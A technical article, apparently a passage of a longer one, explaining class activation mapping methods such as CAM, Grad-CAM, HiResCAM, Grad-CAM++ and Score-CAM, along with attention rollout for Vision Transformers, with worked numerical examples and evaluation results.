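# Class Activation Mapping and Its Use as a Starting Point for Relevance-Based Explanations of Transformers

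## Image classifiers, Vision Transformers and heatmaps

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image raised a classifier's score for a class such as "dog". Researchers devised it for convolutional neural networks, the dominant kind of image classifier in the 2010s. Relevance propagation explains the same score by passing it backward from the output, layer by layer, until every pixel or image patch has a share of it.

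Since 2020, many image classifiers have been Vision Transformers, which process images so differently that neither method can be applied to them unchanged. Relevance-based methods for Transformers start from CAM in two ways. Some borrow its idea of weighting a layer's activations by gradients. Others compute a CAM-like map at the last layer and propagate it back to the input. In both cases, the details depend on how the network computes the score from the pixels.

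### Convolutional classifiers

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of learned weights, called filters, over that grid. At every position it multiplies a filter's weights by the values underneath, sums the products and usually sets negative results to zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The outputs of one filter over all positions form a feature map, a grid with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer with 256 filters produces 256 feature maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack.

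Feature maps get coarser toward the output and respond to more abstract features. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) describe lower layers as detecting edges and colours, and higher layers as detecting objects and body parts, over larger areas and with less spatial precision. In GoogleNet, one of the networks they tested, the last feature maps are 7 cells across for an image 224 pixels wide, so neighbouring cells lie 32 pixels apart.

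The network still has to turn these grids into one number per class. Many networks do this by global average pooling: they replace each feature map by its mean, and a final linear layer takes a weighted sum of the means. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $Z$ for the number of positions,

$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F_k + b_c .$$

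$S_c$ is the logit, or raw score, for class $c$. Averaging discards position, but the averaging and the final weighted sum are both linear, so CAM can easily trace the logit back to locations in the feature maps. This is harder in networks that put several fully connected layers after the convolutions instead.

A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}$. The difference between logit and probability matters for explanation because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the logit for "wolf" falls. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits to generate images that score highly for a class.

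They also used the gradient of a logit to rank the pixels of a given image. The gradient lists, for each pixel value, how fast the logit would change if that value changed slightly. Close to a particular image $I_0$, the network behaves roughly like a linear model:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

A single backward pass through the network (backpropagation, as used in training) computes the whole vector $w$. Simonyan et al. took the absolute value of each entry, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as a map. The same backward pass also gives the gradient of the logit with respect to a feature map or an attention matrix inside the network, and most of the methods in later sections use these internal gradients.

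### Vision Transformers

The Transformer was first designed for language. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Its Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P \times P$ pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ numbers, which a learned linear projection maps to a vector of length $D$ (also 768 in the ViT-Base model), called the patch token. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token to record the patch's position in the image.

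The Vision Transformer also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, making 197 tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image. By the last layer it has gathered information from the patches, and a linear layer computes the logits from it alone.

In between come identical blocks, 12 of them in ViT-Base. Block $\ell$ takes the tokens $z_{\ell-1}$ and computes

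$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

LN is LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales the numbers within each token to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. MLP is a two-layer feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The terms $+\,z_{\ell-1}$ and $+\,z'_\ell$ are skip connections, which add the input to the result so that a token's earlier content is kept along with the update.

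MSA, multi-head self-attention, is the only step that moves information between tokens. From each token the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and combines them as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = A v ,$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the shorter vectors. The matrix $A$ has one row and one column per token, 197 by 197 in the running example. The softmax works along rows, so the entries of a row are positive and add up to one. Row $i$ holds the weights of an average over all the value vectors, and that average is the new information for token $i$. If the class token's row has 0.3 in the column of some patch, 30% of the weight in that average falls on that patch's value vector. This isn't the same as 30% of the influence on the logit, since the value vector may be small, or later layers may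 make no use of it. ViT-Base runs 12 such calculations, called heads, side by side in every block, each with its own matrix, and then merges their outputs.

Two features of this design complicate heatmaps. First, attention is global from the first block. A convolutional feature map stays local for many layers, but a late patch token can contain information from anywhere in the image and may no longer describe its own patch. Second, the class token removes the direct linear path from a grid of features to the logit. The class token is largely a convention. Dosovitskiy's team also tried averaging the patch tokens and feeding the average to a linear classifier, much as a convolutional network does. This performed very poorly at first, but they traced the gap entirely to the learning rate, and with a suitable one the two designs worked about equally well.

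### What a heatmap is supposed to mean

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines attribution as finding the contribution $R^c_i$ of each input feature $x_i$ to a chosen output $S_c$. Arranged in the shape of the image, these contributions form an attribution map, usually with red for features that support the class and blue for features that count against it. However, "contribution" is ambiguous, and people interpret the same map in at least three different ways.

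A heatmap can show sensitivity, which is how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The gradient measures this, but it doesn't measure relevance, which is how much each pixel contributed to the score the image actually got. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector, where sensitivity concerns "what makes this image more/less a car?" and relevance concerns what makes it a car at all.

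A linear model from Ancona's paper illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution. It predicts capital after ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, regardless of the amounts invested. If someone puts 50,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 52,500 to the final capital and the second only 10,000. An extra unit of money would return more in the second investment, even though most of the final capital comes from the first. A heatmap of gradients would therefore mislead anyone who read it as a heatmap of contributions, and vice versa.

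The relevance of each input here is its value multiplied by the gradient, $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, and these relevances add up to the output. Montavon and his co-authors show that this also holds exactly for deep ReLU networks without bias terms. In other networks the products generally don't add up exactly to the output, which is one reason for the more elaborate propagation rules. A correct sum is not enough to make a good explanation, because a method could achieve it by assigning the entire score to the top-left pixel of every image. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) therefore calls for further criteria, such as a sensible relation between a pixel's relevance and its effect on the function.

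The remaining reading is localization, which concerns where the object is in the picture rather than how the classifier works. A correct explanation need not highlight the object, because a classifier can use whatever evidence its training data made useful. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on web images with about 18,000 tags and found that in one family photograph its map for "father" fell mostly on the child. The map failed to locate the father, but it may well have described the network correctly, since photographs tagged "father" tend to have children in them. This kind of accuracy is called faithfulness, meaning how well a heatmap reflects what the model's output depends on.

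### Insertion, deletion and the Pointing Game

Two measures recur in the experiments on these methods, and they test different properties.

Insertion–deletion tests a heatmap's faithfulness. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) use the heatmap to rank an image's pixels from most to least important. For deletion, they replace more and more pixels with a constant value, most important first, and record the probability of the predicted class at each step. If the heatmap picked out what the classifier was using, the probability drops sharply early on, and the area under the curve is small. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the sharp pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap makes the probability rise early and gives a large area.

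The choice of filler can affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk et al. point out that a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon, so for insertion they start from a blurred image to soften such edges. They avoid blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred spot from its surroundings.

The Pointing Game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, is a test of localization. The experimenter names an object category that is present in the image, computes the heatmap for it, and looks only at the map's highest point. If that point lies on an annotated instance of the category, it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss:

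$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\mathrm{Hits}}{\#\mathrm{Hits} + \#\mathrm{Misses}} .$$

The final score is the mean over categories. Zhang's team widened the annotated regions by 15 pixels to make the comparison fair to coarse maps such as CAM's. The experimenter supplies the category, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't affect the score. Scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO images.

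### Attention rollout

The class token's row of a transformer's attention matrix can be displayed as a heatmap. In the last block, the row's 196 patch entries map onto the 14 by 14 grid of image patches. By then, however, each patch token also contains information from other tokens. A large weight therefore shows which token the class token took information from in that block, but not where in the image the information originated.

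Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixing back to the input. They worked on text, but the recipe is the same for image patches. At each block $\ell$, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$. Then mix in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own content, and multiply the results across all $L$ blocks, with later blocks on the left:

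$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)} .$$

Because $R$ is a matrix product, its entry for an input patch and the final class token is the sum of the weights of all paths between them. Each path passes through one token per block, and its weight is the product of the weights along the way. The heatmap is the class token's row of $R$ with the class token's own column removed. The factor of one half keeps every row summing to one, but it also makes the contribution of the skip connections shrink quickly with depth. In a 12-block model, the path that uses only skip connections has a weight of $0.5^{12}$, about 0.0002.

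To test this, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one input word at a time with an "unknown" symbol and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the final layer, these effects had a rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout scores and 0.29 with raw attention. The improvement is large, but the model was small and the task had an unusually clear answer. They also compared both methods with input gradients on a pretrained sentiment classifier, where the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, too low to be useful.

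The authors urge caution because rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. It gives the attention branch and the skip connection equal weight in every block, though training does not force them to contribute equally, and it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words like "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for the exact evolution of the network's hidden states. Rollout also cannot distinguish patches that raised a score from patches that lowered it, an objection made by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*.

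They also observe that rollout gives the same map for every class. Every $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ comes from the forward pass, before the final linear layer has computed any logit, and the formula does not include the class index $c$. For a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" are identical, even if one logit is high and the other low. The heatmap would also stay the same if the final layer were replaced with one that sorts images into indoor and outdoor scenes and the rest of the network were left unchanged.

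## How a class activation map is computed

Unlike attention rollout, CAM starts from the final linear layer: it takes the weights for one class and uses them to add up the feature maps. Dozens of later methods follow the same recipe. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers, write it as

$$L^c = h\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big),$$

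where $A^k$ is feature map $k$, $\alpha^c_k$ is its weight for class $c$, and $h$ is usually a ReLU. The main differences between the methods are how they obtain the weights and how many passes through the network this takes.

### Splitting a logit into positions

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that end in global average pooling and a single linear layer. Both steps are sums, so the pooling over $Z$ positions and the weighting of feature maps can swap order:

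$$S_c - b_c \;=\; \sum_k w^c_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)} .$$

The inner sum $M_c(i,j)$ is the class activation map. It has one value per position, and the mean of those values is the logit, apart from the bias $b_c$, which belongs to no position. Zhou et al. fixed the bias at zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. (They also wrote the pooling as a sum instead of a mean, so in their version the map adds up to the logit.)

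For example, suppose the last convolutional layer produces two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and the weights for "dog" are 2 and −1, with no bias:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M = 2A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}8&0\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each feature map has a mean of 1, so the logit is $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. The mean of $M$ is $(8+0-2-2)/4$, which is also 1. The top-left cell added 2 to the logit, and the two bottom cells each subtracted 0.5.

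Most methods in the family then apply a ReLU. In the example, this leaves an 8 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. The mean of the map is now 2, twice the logit, so the map no longer decomposes the score. An image in which the second feature map was empty would have a logit of 2 and the same heatmap, so a viewer could not tell that evidence against "dog" cancelled half of the evidence for it in the original image.

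Even without the ReLU, the decomposition explains only the last step of the network, from the feature maps to the logit. It doesn't explain why the first feature map has a 4 in its corner. CAM assigns each cell's value to the square of the image that the cell lies over.

### Locating objects without boxes

Zhou's team presented CAM mainly as a way to locate objects. They trained their networks only on image labels, such as "hen", without annotations of where the object was. They took three standard classifiers (AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet), removed the layers near the output, and added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, followed by average pooling and a linear layer. They then trained the modified networks further on the 1.3 million images of ILSVRC, the annual ImageNet competition.

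The new ending made the networks somewhat less accurate. The share of validation images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet and from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet. It rose most for AlexNet, from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%.

To turn a map into a bounding box, Zhou et al. kept the regions above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected one. The competition allows five guesses per image, and a guess counts as correct only if the class is right and the box overlaps the true box enough. The modified GoogLeNet failed on 42.9% of the test images. With a hand-designed rule that proposed tight and loose boxes for the most likely classes, the error fell to 37.1%, which Zhou et al. compare with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on annotated boxes. This comparison favors CAM because AlexNet was the weaker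 architecture. A GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error of 26.7%, and Zhou et al. concede that there was still a long way to go. Still, 37.1% was a striking result in 2015 for a network trained without box annotations.

The same experiments compared average pooling with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature map. Zhou's team expected average pooling to work better for localization. It raises a feature map's score for every part of the object that activates the map, so training encourages the network to find all the parts, whereas under max pooling values below the peak don't affect the score. The localization error on the validation images was 43.00% with average pooling and 45.26% with max pooling, while classification errors were close (35.0% and 35.6%). The localization difference is in the expected direction but small, and it comes from one network of each kind.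 Average pooling is also preferable mathematically, because with max pooling a weighted sum of whole feature maps would show values in cells that contributed nothing to the logit.

### Grad-CAM

Networks such as the original VGG-16 have several fully connected layers after the convolutions, so no single weight connects a feature map to a class. CAM can be used on them only after surgery and retraining, and the heatmap then explains the altered network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by computing the weights from gradients:

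$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the cells to get one weight per feature map. It needs one forward pass and a backward pass that can stop at the chosen layer. It works for any differentiable output, including a word in an image caption.

On a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM. If one cell of feature map $k$ rises by a small amount, the map's mean rises by $1/Z$ of that amount and the logit by $w^c_k/Z$ of it. The gradient is therefore $w^c_k/Z$ at every position. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so

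$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\,M_c(i,j).$$

In the 2-by-2 example, $Z$ is 4 and the Grad-CAM weights are 0.5 and −0.25. Before the ReLU, the map is 2 and 0 in the top row and −0.5 and −0.5 in the bottom row. These values equal the contributions to the logit and sum to 1. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes the constant $1/Z$.

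Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by saying that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the image. In their test with VGG-16 on ILSVRC, the top-1 localization error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. The ReLU therefore helps a lot with drawing boxes around objects, but an explanation of what the classifier relied on should also include the cells that lowered the score.

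A localization score can reveal little about a map. In the same set of tests, Selvaraju and colleagues replaced each gradient with its absolute value, which discards the difference between evidence for and against the class, and the localization error fell slightly, to 58.19%. They point out that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the task barely tests whether a map can separate two classes.

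Grad-CAM on the unmodified VGG-16 localized objects about as well as CAM on the retrained version. Grad-CAM had the lower error with one guess (56.51% against 57.20%), while CAM had the lower error with five (45.14% against 46.41%). The advantage of Grad-CAM is that it does not require changing the classifier.

### What averaging the gradients loses

With pooling and a linear layer on top, the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, so averaging it loses no information. With almost anything else on top, the gradient varies across the map, and averaging removes this variation. This can happen even when the layers above are linear, because a fully connected layer applied to the feature maps without pooling has a separate weight for every cell.

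The second feature map from the example has a 2 in each bottom cell. If such a layer gives the bottom-left cell a weight of 3, the bottom-right cell a weight of −1 and the top cells a weight of 0, the left cell adds 6 to the logit and the right cell subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5, so it assigns a value of 1 to both bottom cells. The heatmap then highlights them equally, although the right cell lowered the logit.

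Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging and multiplying each cell by its own gradient:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

In the example, HiResCAM gives 6 and −2, which are the true contributions. It is exact at the last convolutional layer of any network where a single fully connected layer follows that layer, because the products in the formula are then the terms the network adds to get the logit. The formula is the gradient-times-input rule from the previous section, applied to feature maps instead of pixels.

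Draelos and Carin claim no such guarantee for other networks. When several fully connected layers with ReLUs follow the convolutions, the effect of one cell depends on the values of the others, and there is no unique way to divide the logit among them. For networks that end in average pooling, such as standard ResNets and DenseNets, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer. The choice between HiResCAM and Grad-CAM therefore matters for networks without that pooling step and for layers further from the output.

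To measure the gap, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without pooling and trained them on the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2012. They then computed the distance between each Grad-CAM map and the true contributions. The average distance for each class ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero, because the true contributions on these networks are the HiResCAM map. The experiment therefore measures Grad-CAM's error but does not independently test HiResCAM.

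Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps without knowing which method had produced which map. They tended to find the Grad-CAM maps larger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map larger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM map larger 14% of the time, but for potted plants they more often judged the HiResCAM map larger. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet). A user who judged the methods by how well their maps cover the object would therefore choose Grad-CAM, even though its maps misrepresent the model's calculation.

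LayerCAM also weights each position separately, but it uses only positive gradients:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The inner ReLU removes negative evidence before the feature maps are summed. If one feature map contributes 6 and another −5 to the same cell, HiResCAM gives 1 and LayerCAM gives 6. LayerCAM therefore doesn't add up to the logit, even on simple networks. It is meant for object localization and segmentation. According to Eshghi and colleagues, it produces usable maps from shallower layers, where the grid is finer, and combining these with the deeper maps improves both tasks.

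### Grad-CAM++ and its coefficients

Grad-CAM's averaging also makes smaller occurrences of an object fainter in the heatmap. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hypothetical image in which an object appears in several places. Three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to different occurrences, one in 15 cells, one in 4 and one in 2. Every active cell has a value of 1 and a gradient of 1, and the other cells have zeros. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller occurrences almost vanish even though each active cell matters equally.

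Their remedy is to replace the plain average by a weighted sum of the positive gradients,

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big),$$

with a coefficient $a^{kc}_{ij}$ for every cell. In the hypothetical image, coefficients of 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 would give all three feature maps a weight of 1. For real networks they derive a formula for the coefficients that involves second and third derivatives. It simplifies when the class score is the exponential of the logit and the layers are linear or ReLU layers:

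$$a^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \dfrac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}} .$$

Grad-CAM++ therefore needs only one backward pass, like Grad-CAM.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the maps by multiplying each image by its heatmap, which darkens the regions with low values, and measuring how much confidence the classifier lost. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the average loss was 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. Larger maps have an advantage in this test, whether or not they are more accurate, because they leave more of the image visible. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the average loss was again smaller for Grad-CAM++ (19.53% against 28.54%), but the share of images on which confidence rose was higher for Grad-CAM (21.43% against 18.96%).

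Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, dispute that the Grad-CAM++ coefficients have any effect. They object, among other things, that the derivation starts from one equation per class with many unknowns, which has infinitely many solutions, and that it treats the coefficients as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the feature maps.

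Their more damaging objection is practical: in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, nearly all the coefficients are close to 1/2, because the second term in the denominator is usually tiny compared with 2. For one sample image, they lay between about 0.48 and 0.53, apart from outliers, and results were similar for 10,000 ImageNet-style images. Where the denominator was close to zero, the coefficients became very large in magnitude, with extremes of about −1.4 million and 560,000.

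In the hypothetical image, gradients of 1 give coefficients of 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4. The feature maps then get weights of about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, so the smaller occurrences remain visible. If every coefficient is 1/2, the weights are 7.5, 2 and 1, in the same proportions as Grad-CAM's. The correction depends on gradients much larger than those Lerma and Lucas found in VGG-16.

The remaining feature of Grad-CAM++ is its use of positive gradients. Lerma and Lucas think this explains its better scores, and note that its performance in the original paper dropped considerably when negative gradients were included again. In their own comparison, Grad-CAM++ mostly did no better than Grad-CAM with positive gradients. They also found software that computes this positive-gradient version under the name "Grad-CAM", and other software that takes the gradient of the probability instead of the logit. Two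 heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore come from different calculations.

### Weights from extra forward passes

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing something. Some methods therefore change the input or the network and measure how the score changes. *FD-CAM* (2022) combines this approach with gradient-based weights.

Score-CAM, introduced by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, uses each feature map as a mask. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it, and runs the network on the result. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, write the weight as

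$$\alpha^c_k = S_c(x \odot H_k) - S_c(x_b),$$

where $x$ is the image, $H_k$ the enlarged feature map, $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel, and $x_b$ a baseline input, by default all zeros. The final map is again a weighted sum of the feature maps. Each weight requires its own forward pass, so the network that Zhou's team built from GoogLeNet, with 1,024 feature maps, would need more than a thousand passes for one heatmap.

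Score-CAM's weight measures how well the network recognizes the class from the region where a feature map is active, not how the network uses that feature map. Suppose a feature map responds to dogs' heads but the final layer gives it a weight of zero for "dog". The masked image still shows a dog's head, other feature maps respond to it, and the logit rises. Score-CAM then gives a large weight to a feature map that had no effect on the logit. The masked images are also unlike the classifier's training photographs, which can affect its output, as the choice of filler can in the deletion test.

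Ablation-CAM, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, leaves the image unchanged and removes one feature map at a time from the network, measuring how much the class score changes. In the 2-by-2 example, setting the first feature map to zero lowers the logit from 1 to −1, a drop of 2. Setting the second to zero raises it from 1 to 2, a drop of −1. These drops match the original weights only because both feature maps have a mean of 1. In general, the drop on a pooled network is $w^c_k F_k$, the weight multiplied by the feature map's mean. Using the drop as a weight counts the feature map's magnitude twice, once in the weight and once in the map itself, so strong feature maps dominate more than they do in CAM.

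Ablation-CAM also needs one run per feature map, but each run can start at the layer where the feature map was removed, because the outputs of earlier layers don't change. A later version, Ablation-CAM++, saves time by removing feature maps in groups.

| Method | Weight given to a feature map | Passes per image, with $K$ feature maps | Same as CAM on a pooled network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Weight in the final linear layer | 1 forward | – |
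| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Yes, up to a constant |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at each position | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Yes, up to a constant |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient at each position | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Only if no weight is negative |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | Not in general |
| Score-CAM | Logit for the masked image, minus a baseline | 1 forward, then $K+1$ more | No |
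| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the score without the feature map | 1 forward, then $K$ partial ones | Only if all feature maps have the same mean |

### Explaining one class against another

All these methods explain a single logit. When two classes look alike, their logits depend on much the same evidence, so their heatmaps are similar. Zhang, Gu and colleagues give the example of the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. For the same photograph, Grad-CAM produces nearly identical maps for the two classes, both covering the body. Neither map is wrong, because a blue body raises both logits. But someone who asks why the classifier predicted Blue Grosbeak usually wants to know why it didn't predict Grandala.

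Finer-CAM answers that question by explaining a difference of logits, $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Gradients are linear, so the weights subtract:

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k .$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary Grad-CAM. With $\gamma = 1$, the quantity explained is the log of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, since the softmax gives $P_c/P_d = \exp(S_c - S_d)$. The method needs only the other bird's classifier weights, not a picture of it. By default, Zhang, Gu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average the comparisons with the three most similar classes. The same change of target works with LayerCAM and Score-CAM.

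One might expect the same result from computing two ordinary heatmaps and subtracting them, but the ReLU prevents this. Return to the 2-by-2 example, where "dog" has weights 2 and −1, and add the class "wolf" with weights 2 and −3. The logits are 1 and −1. After the ReLU, both classes have the same heatmap, an 8 in the top-left corner, and subtracting one from the other leaves nothing. Finer-CAM with $\gamma = 1$ subtracts the weights first, which gives 0 and 2, and the map becomes

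$$0\cdot A^1 + 2\cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&4\end{pmatrix},$$

whose mean is 2, the difference between the logits. The top-left corner favours both animals equally and drops out. The bottom row counts against both, but more strongly against "wolf", so it is the whole reason that "dog" came out ahead. A highlighted region in a Finer-CAM map can thus be evidence against the winning class.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues tested the method by training linear classifiers on top of a pretrained image encoder. They hid the 5% of pixels with the highest values in the map and measured how much more confidence the target class lost than the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this relative drop was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 with the comparison added. It also improved, by smaller amounts, on the other two datasets they report. The ordinary deletion score barely changed (0.079 against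 0.076 on the birds, and no change for Grad-CAM on the other two). They argue that deletion is the wrong test here because it ignores the similar class. That is reasonable, but relative drop measures almost exactly what Finer-CAM is designed to find, so some improvement was expected.

### Coarse grids and smooth heatmaps

A class activation map has one value for each cell in the grid of the layer it comes from, so the size of the grid limits the detail the map can show. The last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid in VGG-16 and a 7 by 7 grid in GoogLeNet. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for segmentation, the maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. They attributed this to the 14 by 14 grid. Zhou's team removed several layers from GoogLeNet, partly to get a finer grid. Their 14 by 14 version had a localization error of 43.00%, compared with 49.34% for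 the original 7 by 7 version, although the original was the better classifier. They attributed the difference to resolution, but the two networks also had different last layers.

Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps get progressively worse toward the input, where feature maps respond to local patterns rather than whole objects. Gradients also become less reliable there, so Relevance-CAM takes its weights from layer-wise relevance propagation instead. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level gradient map called guided backpropagation. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows features such as stripes and whiskers. However, guided backpropagation looks nearly the same for every class, so little of the fine detail is specific to the class being explained.

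The heatmaps in papers look much smoother than the grids behind them because software enlarges the grids by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with intermediate values. In the 2-by-2 example on a 224-pixel image, each cell is 112 pixels wide. After the ReLU, the top-left cell is 8 and the cell below it is 0. Interpolation makes the colour fade from one centre to the other, so it extends 56 pixels into the lower cell, whose contribution was negative before the ReLU. On a 7-by-7 grid, the colour extends 16 pixels into the neighbouring cell in the same way. Interpolation produces both the sharp-looking peak and the soft edge around it, and the network computed nothing at that scale.

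After many convolutions, the value in each cell of the map depends on an area of the image considerably larger than the square beneath it, so the evidence may lie outside the coloured region. The software also usually rescales each map so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. A map with a peak of 8 can therefore look identical to one with a peak of 0.08, even if the first map's class had by far the highest score and the second's had almost no support in the image.

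## What class activation maps show about a classifier

A positive value in a Grad-CAM cell means that the feature maps active there have, on balance, positive weights for the class. Users usually want to conclude more, for example that the network can tell a cat from a dog, that it made an understandable mistake, that it relies on a shortcut, or that the coloured region is the object. Each of these conclusions needs different support.

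### Two classes in one image

Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps for two classes on a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. With VGG-16, the "tiger cat" map covered only the cat and the "boxer" map only the dog. They found similar results for a network that answers questions about images. When they asked the network about the colour of a fire hydrant with a red base and a yellow cap, the map highlighted the base for the answer "red", the cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red".

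A user infers from such a pair of maps that the network associates the two classes with different evidence. This inference is sound for Grad-CAM because both maps combine the same feature maps and differ only in the weights. *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection* (2016) likewise suggests drawing CAMs for classes other than the correct one to get an idea of which features the network has learned to recognize.

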